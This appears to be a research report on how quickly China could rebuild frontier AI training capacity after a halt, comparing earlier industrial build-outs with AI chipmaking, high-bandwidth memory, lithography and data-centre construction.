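| Subsidy | Estimated amount, 2006–2013 | Extra profit per yuan, if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Entry (cheap coastal land, faster licences) | 431 billion yuan | 0.32 |
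| Production (cheap steel, export credit) | 156 billion yuan | 0.50 |
| Investment (cheap long-term loans, tax relief) | 37 billion yuan | 0.74 |
| All three together | 624 billion yuan | 0.18 |

The shipbuilding subsidies raised China's share of the world market from 29% to 42%. They more than doubled investment and the number of new yards. About 70% of the additional production replaced ships that Japan and South Korea would have built, so the world's output grew much less than China's.

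Most of the money went to entry subsidies, which attracted small, inefficient yards. Many stood idle when orders collapsed after the financial crisis, and the number of active yards fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020. Unlike in solar, costs did not fall as the yards gained experience. Barwick and colleagues think this is because the technology was already mature, since shipbuilders had been making bulk carriers and tankers for decades.

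A government trying to restart AI training would probably accept a poor financial return, so the findings on rapid expansion are more relevant to it. Shipyards paid extra to expand quickly, and these adjustment costs made up more than half the cost of investments above 50 million yuan. In the simulation, production and investment subsidies returned 0.38 yuan per yuan spent during the boom of 2006–2008 and 0.70 during the slump that followed, when yards had spare capacity. About 90% of the actual subsidy money went out during the boom.

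Other countries' shipbuilding programmes also have a mixed record, according to *Industrial Policy* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2024), sometimes even when judged by growth alone.

### The C919: an airliner with foreign engines

The state-owned Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC) builds the C919, a single-aisle airliner that competes with the Airbus A320. By early 2016 its first flight was at least two years late (Fortune, 2016). China's regulator certified the aircraft in September 2022, and China Eastern Airlines put it into service in May 2023 (Fortune, 2024). COMAC had delivered 43 by the end of September 2026 (Global Times, *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level*, 2026), or about 11 a year since the first delivery in December 2022.

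COMAC had money and customers. State shareholders put 44 billion yuan ($6.3 billion) into the company in 2025, according to Gulf Times, and the three largest state-owned airlines had committed to buy large numbers of its aircraft. COMAC planned to build 100 in 2026 and 200 a year by 2029.

The C919's dependence on foreign parts was a serious weakness. Analysts at Bank of America counted 48 American suppliers, 26 European and only 14 Chinese, according to ch-aviation. The engines come from CFM International, a joint venture between GE Aerospace and the French company Safran. In May 2025 the United States suspended exports of jet engines to China, reportedly for about a month. COMAC delivered 15 C919s that year. It had originally aimed for 75 and reportedly cut the target to 25, according to Chen in *C919 Deliveries Fall Short Despite Reported Cuts To Production Target*.

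A one-month suspension is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, and COMAC was also short of workers. But the US Commerce Department has since begun to limit the number of parts it licenses for COMAC, according to ch-aviation's *US caps aircraft parts exports to COMAC*. The company's deliveries fell by 35% in 2026 as trade tensions restricted its access to Western engines and avionics, according to CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?*.

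The C919 is a usable airliner. Each one makes an average of 3.2 flights a day, compared with 3.7 for an A320, according to the industry report that Global Times cites. With state backing, China has developed the aircraft but has not yet been able to build many.

### What the fast cases had in common

Five conditions recur in the build-outs that grew quickly:

| Case | Known design | Obtainable inputs | Many repeatable units | Tolerance for waste | Foreign suppliers or buyers |
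|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | Yes, bought abroad | Yes | Yes | Loss-making lines | Suppliers |
| Solar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Idle factories | Both |
| Masks | Yes | Yes, after a fabric shortage | Yes | Uneven quality | Buyers, from March |
| Ships | Yes, mature types | Yes | Partly | Idle shipyards | Buyers |
| Invasive ventilators | Yes | No | Yes | Very little for faults | Both, with late deliveries |
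| C919 | New to COMAC | No | Yes, but few so far | For losses, not for faults | Suppliers, under export limits |

A company with a known design can start building without years of research. If the design uses repeatable units, such as production lines or bridge beams, the company can spread the cost of special equipment across many copies.

Tolerance for waste can mean accepting financial losses or accepting faulty products. The government can accept losses in almost any industry, as it has with COMAC, but tolerance for faulty products depends on their use. Manufacturers could still sell poor masks outside hospitals, whereas an airliner or an invasive ventilator has to be safe every time.

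Foreign firms taught China to mass-produce high-speed trains, and foreign customers bought most of its early solar panels and ships. Openness to other countries contributed least to the mask surge, which happened before exports resumed.

Six cases are too few to show which of the five conditions are essential. The clearest difference between the fast and slow cases is whether the inputs were obtainable, but ventilators and airliners also have to pass demanding safety approval. Better access to parts might therefore have sped them up less than the table suggests.

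### Can the state create these conditions?

Defenders of the AI comparison can reply that the state helped create these conditions. In 2003 China had no reliable high-speed train ready for mass production, so the railway ministry bought foreign designs. When solar manufacturers lost their European customers, Beijing built up a market at home, and when mask makers ran short of fabric, Sinopec installed new production lines. So a country that lacks these conditions today may have them in a few years.

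The reply is sound, but the time required varies widely. Sinopec needed 76 days for its whole fabric project. Domestic demand for solar panels took about three years to grow noticeably, and Chinese factories, with foreign teachers, took about five years to start producing high-speed trains in quantity. China's own engine for the C919, the CJ-1000A, was still approaching final certification in 2026, according to ch-aviation, more than three years after the first C919 entered the fleet.

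A long halt to frontier AI training could give China time to replace foreign chipmaking technology too, if the agreement allowed that work to continue. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban research into better chips and better ways of making them, so a government that decided to restart training would have to begin with the designs, machines and suppliers it already had.

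## AI chips: state funding and dependence on foreign tools and memory

AI chips are probably the hardest part of frontier training capacity for China to replace. As of late 2026, Chinese companies design AI chips and can manufacture the processors at home, but they can't buy the best machines for printing circuits or make enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Imported parts also held back China's ventilator makers in 2020, but the foreign suppliers of those parts wanted to sell, whereas foreign governments now forbid many of the sales that Chinese chipmakers need. Beijing has been trying to end this dependence since 2014.

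### How a factory makes an AI chip

Engineers lay out a chip's circuit with specialised software, most of it from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and from Siemens. A factory, or fab, then builds the circuit layer by layer on a wafer, a thin silicon disc 30 cm across. For each layer, deposition machines cover the wafer with a thin film and a coating that reacts to light. A lithography machine projects a pattern on to the coating, a chemical bath washes part of the coating away, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film underneath. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times, with cleaning and inspection in between. Machines then test each die, a single rectangle of circuitry, to see whether it works, and saws cut the wafer apart.

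Memory plants use similar methods to make DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. To turn it into HBM, they grind the dies thin, stack eight or more of them and connect them with copper wires running vertically through the silicon. In the last step, packaging, a factory places the processor dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon with thousands of very fine connections. A fault in packaging is expensive because it ruins parts that have already passed their tests.

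China's dependence on other countries varies greatly between these steps:

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | China's position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | American software companies | Huawei and others design their own AI chips |
| Lithography | ASML of the Netherlands | First domestic machines of an older type |
| Deposition and etching | American and Japanese toolmakers | Strong domestic toolmakers |
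| Inspection and testing | American and Japanese toolmakers | Still reliant on imports |
| HBM | Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea | Small output at a low yield |
| Packaging | European and Japanese toolmakers | A large, experienced industry with access to most tools |

### Export controls

ASML has never shipped an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to China. The Dutch government licensed one sale in 2018 but, under American pressure, did not renew the licence. In 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC. In October 2022 it restricted exports of the best AI chips and the equipment to make them, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own limits on equipment in 2023. The United States also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024.

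Chinese companies prepared for the controls and sometimes evaded them. In an analysis of Huawei's chip production, Epoch AI reports that Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company. Chinese firms also stockpiled 10 to 13 million HBM stacks before the memory rules took effect. When analysts took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, they found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Part of China's recent output therefore reflects how well it stocked up before the controls, and is weak evidence of what it could make after a long halt.

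### What the state's money has bought

The government's main financial tool is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, often called the Big Fund. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, when the large state-owned banks supplied a third of the money. The total of about 687 billion yuan is slightly more than the 624 billion that Barwick and colleagues estimated for shipbuilding subsidies. The sums are not equivalent, because the fund buys shares that keep some value and has not yet invested all of the latest round. Cities and provinces also have their own chip funds.

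The city of Hefei, which also subsidised solar production lines, helped found the memory maker CXMT in 2016, and the national fund invested later. CXMT now earns 10% of the world's DRAM revenue and ranks fourth (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). The fund also backed SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and several makers of chip equipment.

Wuhan Hongxin (HSMC) is the best-known failure. Its founders, who had no record in chipmaking, started the company in 2017 with a planned investment of 128 billion yuan, and a district government in Wuhan provided land and early finance. They hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, and bought an ASML lithography machine. Soon after the machine arrived, they pledged it, still unused, to a bank as security for a loan. In July 2020 the district government disclosed that the project was short of money. It later took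 over the company, which dismissed its staff in early 2021 without having produced a chip.

HSMC is mostly an example of poor supervision by local officials, since the promised private money never came and the engineers' work was never tested. But it also shows a difference from solar, where a new company in 2005 could buy a complete production line with the process built into the machines. HSMC had an advanced machine and a famous engineer, but still needed many billions of yuan and years of work before it could sell anything.

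### SMIC's advanced chips without EUV

Lithography machines can print finer lines with shorter-wavelength light. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm), but SMIC has to use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nm, in "immersion" machines that put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. For the finest layers, SMIC splits one pattern into several exposures, a method called multipatterning. Each extra exposure takes machine time and must line up almost perfectly with the previous one.

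With this method, SMIC made a 7 nm-class processor for a Huawei phone in 2023, sooner than many American officials had expected. (Names like "7 nm" label generations of technology and no longer measure any part of the circuit.) SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors, the switches that do the calculating, into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm until at least the end of the decade, and TSMC's processes to remain about twice as dense throughout.

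Multipatterning also tends to lower the yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but a standard formula shows why they matter more for AI chips than for phones:

yield ≈ e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone processors with an area of 137 mm² work. The same defect density would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies intact, compared with 18% of the 665 mm² dies in the Ascend 910C and 35% of the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. The 70% is an assumption, and manufacturers can save some damaged dies by switching off the faulty part. Still, the lower yield of large dies probably explains why Huawei chose smaller ones once it had to rely on SMIC, even though this reduced the computing power of each chip.

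### Domestic lithography machines

China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in July 2026, according to Li's *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026). The chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong were due to receive the first ones by the end of the year. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) points out that only a month earlier, the AI Futures Project had expected such machines on a commercial scale around the mid-2030s.

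The forecast now looks too cautious, but the deliveries have not disproved it. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that China's lithography programme is aiming for five DUV machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML. A fab also needs months to find out whether a new machine can print well all day, and Chinese fabs already own many ASML machines, which set the standard that new machines have to meet.

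Domestic EUV machines are further away. China has a prototype that has not yet made any chips, according to James. In October a Shanghai start-up presented a 15-watt EUV light source. The source is three to five years from mass production, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. ASML's production machines use sources of several hundred watts, and a weaker source exposes wafers more slowly. An EUV machine also needs extremely smooth mirrors and a vacuum chamber. China remains far behind ASML, according to Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. Epoch AI does not expect domestic EUV production until after 2030.

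### Chip output in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, close to the 812,000 shipments listed in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head shipped 265,000, and Cambricon and Kunlunxin shipped about 116,000 each. Chinese companies, including smaller suppliers, produced about 1.6 million chips in total, while Nvidia delivered 2.2 million to China.

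For 2026, the research firm TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese AI chips to grow by more than 83%. At that rate, all Chinese suppliers together would ship about 3 million. Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei is 1.5 million, the same number that Huawei itself reportedly expects. Epoch AI built up its estimate from the memory available for each model:

| Huawei chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
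|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from stocks and 2025 smuggling | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI itself describes the figure in the row for smuggled memory as highly speculative. The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. It implies nearly a million working stacks, at four per chip, but *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume in late November.

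Half of the 1.5 million chips are the 950PR, which Huawei designed to process users' input, one stage of running a finished model. Training chips have to move much more data. The 1.5 million chips have a combined nominal speed equal to that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, or about 500,000 without the 950PR. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM account for only about 120,000 of the 500,000, because each is about half as fast as an H100.

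Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 23 million H100s. Huawei's share of the two companies' combined computing power is less than 4% using Epoch AI's median estimates for both, and about 6% at the upper end of its range.

It is uncertain how many of its AI chips China still imports. According to the TrendForce figures in Deng (2026), *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, foreign suppliers had 34% of the Chinese AI server market in 2025 and will have 21% in 2026. Shipment figures in Tom's Hardware put the foreign share of chips at 59% in 2025, and the investment bank Bernstein put Nvidia's share alone at 40%. Some of these estimates probably count servers or sales value, while others count chips. Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall to 8% in 2026. Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to China in the first half of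 that year, after American export controls and pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese chips.

About 2.2 million foreign chips arrived in China in 2025, more than China produces in a year, though many were probably versions that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy American rules. Even if imports had stopped, China could use these chips in a restart, provided they were intact and an agreement had not removed them.

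### Speed per chip

Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the version with HBM, performs 1 PFLOPS (10¹⁵ operations per second) on 8-bit numbers. The H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, performs about 2. On 4-bit numbers, the 950DT reaches 2 PFLOPS and Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5. The gap in memory speed is smaller, with the 950DT moving 4 terabytes per second and the B300 moving 8. If a 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it provides as much memory speed per dollar as the B300 but less than a third as much computing speed.

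Epoch AI expects the largest gap in nominal speed between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips to grow from about 7 times now to 17.5 times in 2027, as Nvidia introduces new models. It expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. The practical gap is probably wider, because Nvidia's software makes fuller use of each chip. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it returned to Nvidia chips.

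### Memory and the Ascend 960

In September 2026 Huawei split its next chip, the Ascend 960, into two versions. It moved the training version, the 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to the state newspaper article *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026). Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, so the 960 should roughly match an H100. At the event where it announced the change, Huawei also admitted that it cannot make enough chips to meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

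Launching the chip earlier does not give Huawei more memory. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information that Huawei has told some customers the 960DT will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei reportedly asked some of them to find the memory themselves, because Chinese manufacturers can't supply enough. American rules forbid both Samsung and SK Hynix from selling this memory to China. Both say they comply, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. Downing notes that Huawei already ships chips with HBM under its own brand without naming a manufacturer.

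The Information relied on anonymous dealers and customers and gave no volumes, so the scale of this trade is unknown. Prices suggest the shortage is real. A dealer in Shenzhen said one stack of HBM3E, the memory used in many current AI chips, now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese companies raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50% in September.

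CXMT is China's best hope for replacing Korean memory. It had begun making HBM3E in small quantities by August, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In late October, Reuters reported that CXMT expected to start limited production within two months, so the August output was probably for samples. Popa's summary of that report gives CXMT's yield as 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3.

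CXMT therefore has to process between 2.3 and 3.5 times as many wafers as SK Hynix for the same number of working parts. Stacking makes this worse, because one bad layer can spoil the whole stack:

stack yield = (yield per layer)^(number of layers)

If all the losses came from stacking eight layers, a stack yield of 25% would mean that 84% of layers survive, and a yield of 70% would mean 96%. These figures are illustrative, since CXMT also loses dies before stacking. Modest improvements at each layer could nearly triple output from the same wafers, and small errors can greatly reduce it.

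### Reasons to expect rapid growth

Growth in Chinese AI chips, at 83 to 88% a year, is faster than the solar boom's 76%, and it starts from a far larger industry. Demand is not a constraint, because China's internet companies want more chips than they can get and the government steers them towards domestic ones. According to Ma, the smaller designer MetaX began mass-producing a chip in May that it says uses an entirely domestic manufacturing process.

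Li (2026) writes in *China's AI chips hit three walls* that the competition in China has also moved from finer circuits to memory, packaging and links between chips. China is well placed in packaging because companies such as JCET have done this work for foreign customers for decades, and export controls do not cover most of the machines. Huawei plans to stack processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area without EUV. It is testing the method on phone chips, which are smaller and cooler, but the first Ascend chip to use it is not due until 2030.

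Larger clusters can partly make up for weaker chips. Huawei's current system, the CloudMatrix 384, joins 384 chips with fast optical links, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 systems of Ascend 910C chips, according to *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (TechNode, 2026). At 384 chips each, that would be about 384,000 chips. The next system connects up to 8,192 chips, and Huawei intends the one after that for models of up to 10 trillion parameters (weights), according to *Huawei Connect 2026* (Li, 2026). Chinese AI companies that must use Ascend chips also have good reason to help Huawei improve its software.

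Epoch AI thinks CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, could increase its HBM wafer capacity tenfold between the end of 2026 and 2030. In an optimistic scenario for all Chinese memory makers, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Huawei and CXMT will also present research on advanced memory at a leading chip conference in February 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research*.

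For a restart, chip output may also be better compared with the needs of a single training run than with Nvidia's output. A government that wants to train one very capable model needs enough chips for that run, however many its rivals can buy. A few hundred thousand H100-equivalents a year is a serious capability for that purpose.

### Reasons to expect shortages to last

Huawei's growth in 2026 came mainly from the 950PR, which has no HBM. About two-thirds of its chips with HBM rely on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would make chips equivalent to around 1 million H100s in 2028. That is only slightly more than its total output in 2026, when it could also use the stockpile, smuggled parts and slower memory. Huawei could keep making chips with slower memory, but those are poorly suited to training.

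Smuggling would be hard to expand to the scale needed. If Huawei obtained ten times as much foreign HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies supplied, its output would reach about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. That much foreign HBM would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. The figure of 12 to 18 million for 2030 also depends on a very steep rise after 2028, and on chips whose specifications Huawei has not published.

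Once Huawei has enough HBM, SMIC's manufacturing limits will restrict how much computing power it can pair with each gigabyte. Huawei can add more or larger processor dies, but larger dies have more defects and larger packages fail more often. Hess (2026) reports in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* that CXMT is trying to expand despite restrictions on importing critical equipment.

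The largest clusters can lose speed when their chips exchange data. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack and Huawei's 384-chip system, every chip can communicate at full speed with every other. In the 8,192-chip system, data between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this slows a training run. A cluster of weaker chips also needs more electricity and cooling for the same work, which makes the data centre harder to build.

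The sceptical case is stronger for the next two years, because yields and stocks of memory already limit production. The forecasts for 2029 and 2030 are much less certain. An estimate of China's progress in DUV machines looked too pessimistic within a month, and forecasts of Chinese memory production could also be too pessimistic.

### Which conditions for speed chipmaking meets

The fast build-outs all had known designs, obtainable inputs, repeatable units, tolerance for waste, and foreign suppliers or buyers. Chipmaking also has known designs, at least for processors. SMIC can keep making the Ascend 950 without new research, but CXMT is still learning to make HBM3E memory.

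AI hardware also has repeatable units. A fab prints the same die hundreds of thousands of times, and a cluster contains thousands of identical chips. But chip production is harder to expand in small steps than face-mask production, because the smallest efficient fab costs billions of dollars and its machines depend on one another.

The government can accept financial losses in this industry too, and testing removes most faulty chips before anyone uses them. But unlike surplus solar panels, which only cost money, spoiled HBM stacks use up wafers and machine time that the country is short of, so a low yield slows the build-out.

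China lacks key inputs for making AI chips. No Chinese company can yet supply an EUV machine, and none makes HBM in large volumes. By contrast, Sinopec could relieve the shortage of mask fabric in weeks because the raw material was common and China could make the machines. Purchase guarantees and cheap credit would not help chipmakers much, since they can already sell every AI chip they make.

Kawasaki and Siemens taught Chinese firms to build high-speed trains, but foreign suppliers are no longer free to do the same for chips. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, so Beijing cannot make sellers compete for its business, and no offer will succeed if the Dutch government refuses to allow the sale. Packaging is the exception, because European companies still sell China most of the necessary machines.

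### Why a new chip factory takes years

Sinopec put its first mask-fabric line in a converted warehouse, but a chip fab needs a building that isolates the machines from vibration and keeps almost all dust out of the air, along with supplies of very pure water and gases. Construction alone usually takes about two years. A government can shorten that by adding workers, speeding up permits and ordering machines early, all of which China does well.

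Learning to run the fab is harder to speed up. A face-mask machine makes a mask in less than a second, so its operator sees a fault at once. An advanced wafer spends months in a fab, and Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend chip takes five months from wafer start to completion. Engineers who change an early step may have to wait most of that time to see whether the finished chip improved. They can run many trials in parallel and test some steps separately, but each round of improvement builds on the results of the last. Even a working fab with all the inputs it needs would take about five months to deliver the first additional chips.

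Converting a working plant is much quicker than building a new one. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise the number of wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. This is the closest parallel in chipmaking to a nappy factory switching to masks. The 30,000 would still be only about 9% of CXMT's DRAM capacity, so in an emergency Beijing could order the company to make far more HBM in place of ordinary memory for phones and computers. Devoting half its capacity to HBM would mean nearly six times as many HBM wafers. The stacking lines would then have to grow just as fast, and the United States controls sales to China by the companies that make most of the machines for filling the vertical connections with copper.

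## Data centres, electricity and bringing a training cluster into service

Data centres are the part of frontier training capacity most like a railway or a solar plant. They consist mainly of concrete, cables, cooling equipment and power lines, which China makes and installs in huge quantities, and builders can reuse one design, as they did with railway viaducts. Even so, the first buildings at China's large new AI sites have taken 15 to 20 months to come into service, and engineers must then get thousands of chips to work together without frequent breakdowns.

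### What a training site needs

Modern AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power in the same space as the average server, so an ordinary data centre usually can't host them. A training site needs a strong grid connection, backup generators, and cooling towers or chillers to remove the heat. Engineers measure a site's energy overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity the site uses divided by the electricity its computers use. MIIT's 2026–2030 plan for the information industry gives a PUE of 1.25 for new large sites in 2025 and sets a target below 1.2 for 2030. At a PUE of 1.25, a site whose computers draw 1 GW needs 1.25 GW from the grid.

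Network cards connect the servers to switches, and optical transceivers turn electrical signals into light for the longer links. Cunningham (2026) calculates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that 16,000 Ascend chips would fill about 42 of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems and draw about 23 megawatts (MW). Only clusters of several hundred thousand chips need close to a gigawatt.

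### From cleared land to working chips

Three large sites in Inner Mongolia, a cool and windy region north-west of Beijing, have published or visible start dates:

| Site | Work began | First operation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 months |
| VNET, Ulanqab | March 2024 | July 2025 | 15 months |
| Envision, Ulanqab | April 2025 (scheduled) | August 2026 | 16 months |

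Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* give the dates for the first two sites, based mostly on satellite images. For Envision, the start date comes from the schedule in Data Center Map's *Envision Galaxy Campus*, and the opening date from Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Envision plans 2 GW for the whole campus, so the opening does not mean that 2 GW of computers are running.

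The table leaves out any negotiations over land and power that took place before the ground was cleared. At VNET's site, clearing began at about the time the company signed its agreement with the city.

Later buildings have not been quicker. VNET had four buildings running after 20 months, but the next four, on land cleared in late 2024, are likely to take about two years each. At Horinger, the second and third AI buildings began operating in May and August 2026, almost three years after land clearing began. Epoch AI estimates 550 days for a similar Huawei building in Wuhu, in eastern China.

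These times are much longer than the world record of about four months, which Finke cites. The reason may be a wait for chips rather than slow building, because a company gains little by finishing a hall before it has chips to put in it. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* concludes that China can put up a gigawatt building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. The article summarises a Bloomberg report, based on one anonymous source, that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished such a site and switched on part of it. The source did not say where the site is or how long it took to build.

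### DeepSeek's site in Ulanqab

The best-known Chinese plan of this kind is DeepSeek's, and articles about it often merge several reports of different quality. The earliest evidence comes from the company itself, which advertised jobs in Ulanqab in April 2026 for people to manage a data centre from the start of construction to its operation, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026).

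The 1 GW figure comes from a late-July Bloomberg report, relayed in 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026). Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that DeepSeek would build part of the capacity and rent the rest, and wanted some of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek did not comment, but one of its job adverts mentions building a gigawatt-scale campus, without clearly linking it to Ulanqab.

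A second Bloomberg report, in September, said DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips there (Ukrainian version by Сизов, 2026, *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*). One source said DeepSeek did not currently plan to train models on them. Delivery could take more than a year, because a memory shortage limits Huawei to a few hundred thousand 950DTs in 2026.

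Epoch AI's projection for the next building at Horinger implies about 1.8 kilowatts per 950DT chip. At that rate, 160,000 chips would draw about 280 MW, and DeepSeek would need about 560,000 to use a full gigawatt. That is more than the roughly 320,000 Epoch AI expects Huawei to make for all its customers in 2026.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Power capacity is a poor measure of computing capacity when the chips differ so much. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) therefore estimated for Epoch AI how much computing capacity one of China's largest sites has.

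The estimate of the campus's computing power starts with the cooling units visible in satellite images. Their type, size and number indicate how much heat each building could remove, and so how much power its computers could use. The estimate excludes the northern part of the campus, where the buildings have too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. The other four buildings could support 286 MW. Three of them appeared to be running, judging by the coloured blur of spinning fans and, at one building, vapour above a tower.

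Epoch AI then multiplied the capacity by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use in the surrounding district, which left 170 MW for the three working buildings. Cottier and Bye assumed that chips take four months from sale to deployment and that each building held the models Huawei was selling at the time. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

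Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The estimate for Horinger has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3 to 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One is VNET's site in Ulanqab, which Epoch AI estimates at 123,000 H100-equivalents, about 11% of Colossus 2.

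According to Epoch AI, the largest site in the world had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, so Horinger is two years behind the record. The record has since doubled every seven months, while Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The campus is also a poor model for a secret restart, since analysts could count its cooling towers in commercial satellite images.

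### East Data, West Computing

Many of the new sites are in the north and west because of a national programme called "East Data, West Computing", which places data centres where land and renewable power are plentiful and connects them to the crowded eastern cities. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* dates the programme's launch to 2021 and describes a site in Hebei province, chosen for its wind and sun, where Alibaba runs the equivalent of 32,000 H100s. Distance from the cities is only a small drawback for training, because no user is waiting for an answer.

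Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363 EFLOPS by August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that pace, capacity doubles in under a year, faster than China's solar output did during its boom.

National totals are harder to interpret. MIIT's plan contains the figure for the end of 2025 and the target for 2030. The other totals appear in reports by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), in Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025) and in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

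| Date | Official AI computing capacity |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 EFLOPS |
| August 2025 | 780 EFLOPS |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS |
| March 2026 | 1,882 EFLOPS |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 EFLOPS |

A nearly eighteenfold rise during 2025 is hard to believe. Part of the jump may come from a change in which data centres officials count or in the number format, since chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. The earlier target in MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* also fits the low series. The plan called for over 300 EFLOPS in total by 2025, with 35% for AI, or about 105 EFLOPS.

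The new target is to grow from 1,590 to 9,800 EFLOPS in five years, or 44% a year. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so if MIIT counts 16-bit operations, China would have to add the equivalent of an average of about 1.6 million H100s a year. Huawei's entire output in 2026 is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. The plan also calls for clusters of 10,000 chips and of 100,000 or more, and for greater use of domestic chips, so its success depends heavily on Chinese chip production.

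Money is less of an obstacle. According to Tom's Hardware, Beijing is drafting a separate plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on AI data centres over five years, with at least 80% of the technology coming from Chinese suppliers.

### Under-used local centres

Local governments promoted data centres much as they had promoted solar factories, and some appear to have built ahead of demand. By mid-2024, China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres, according to Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025). According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in the far west, kept approving large sites even as demand for computing slowed.

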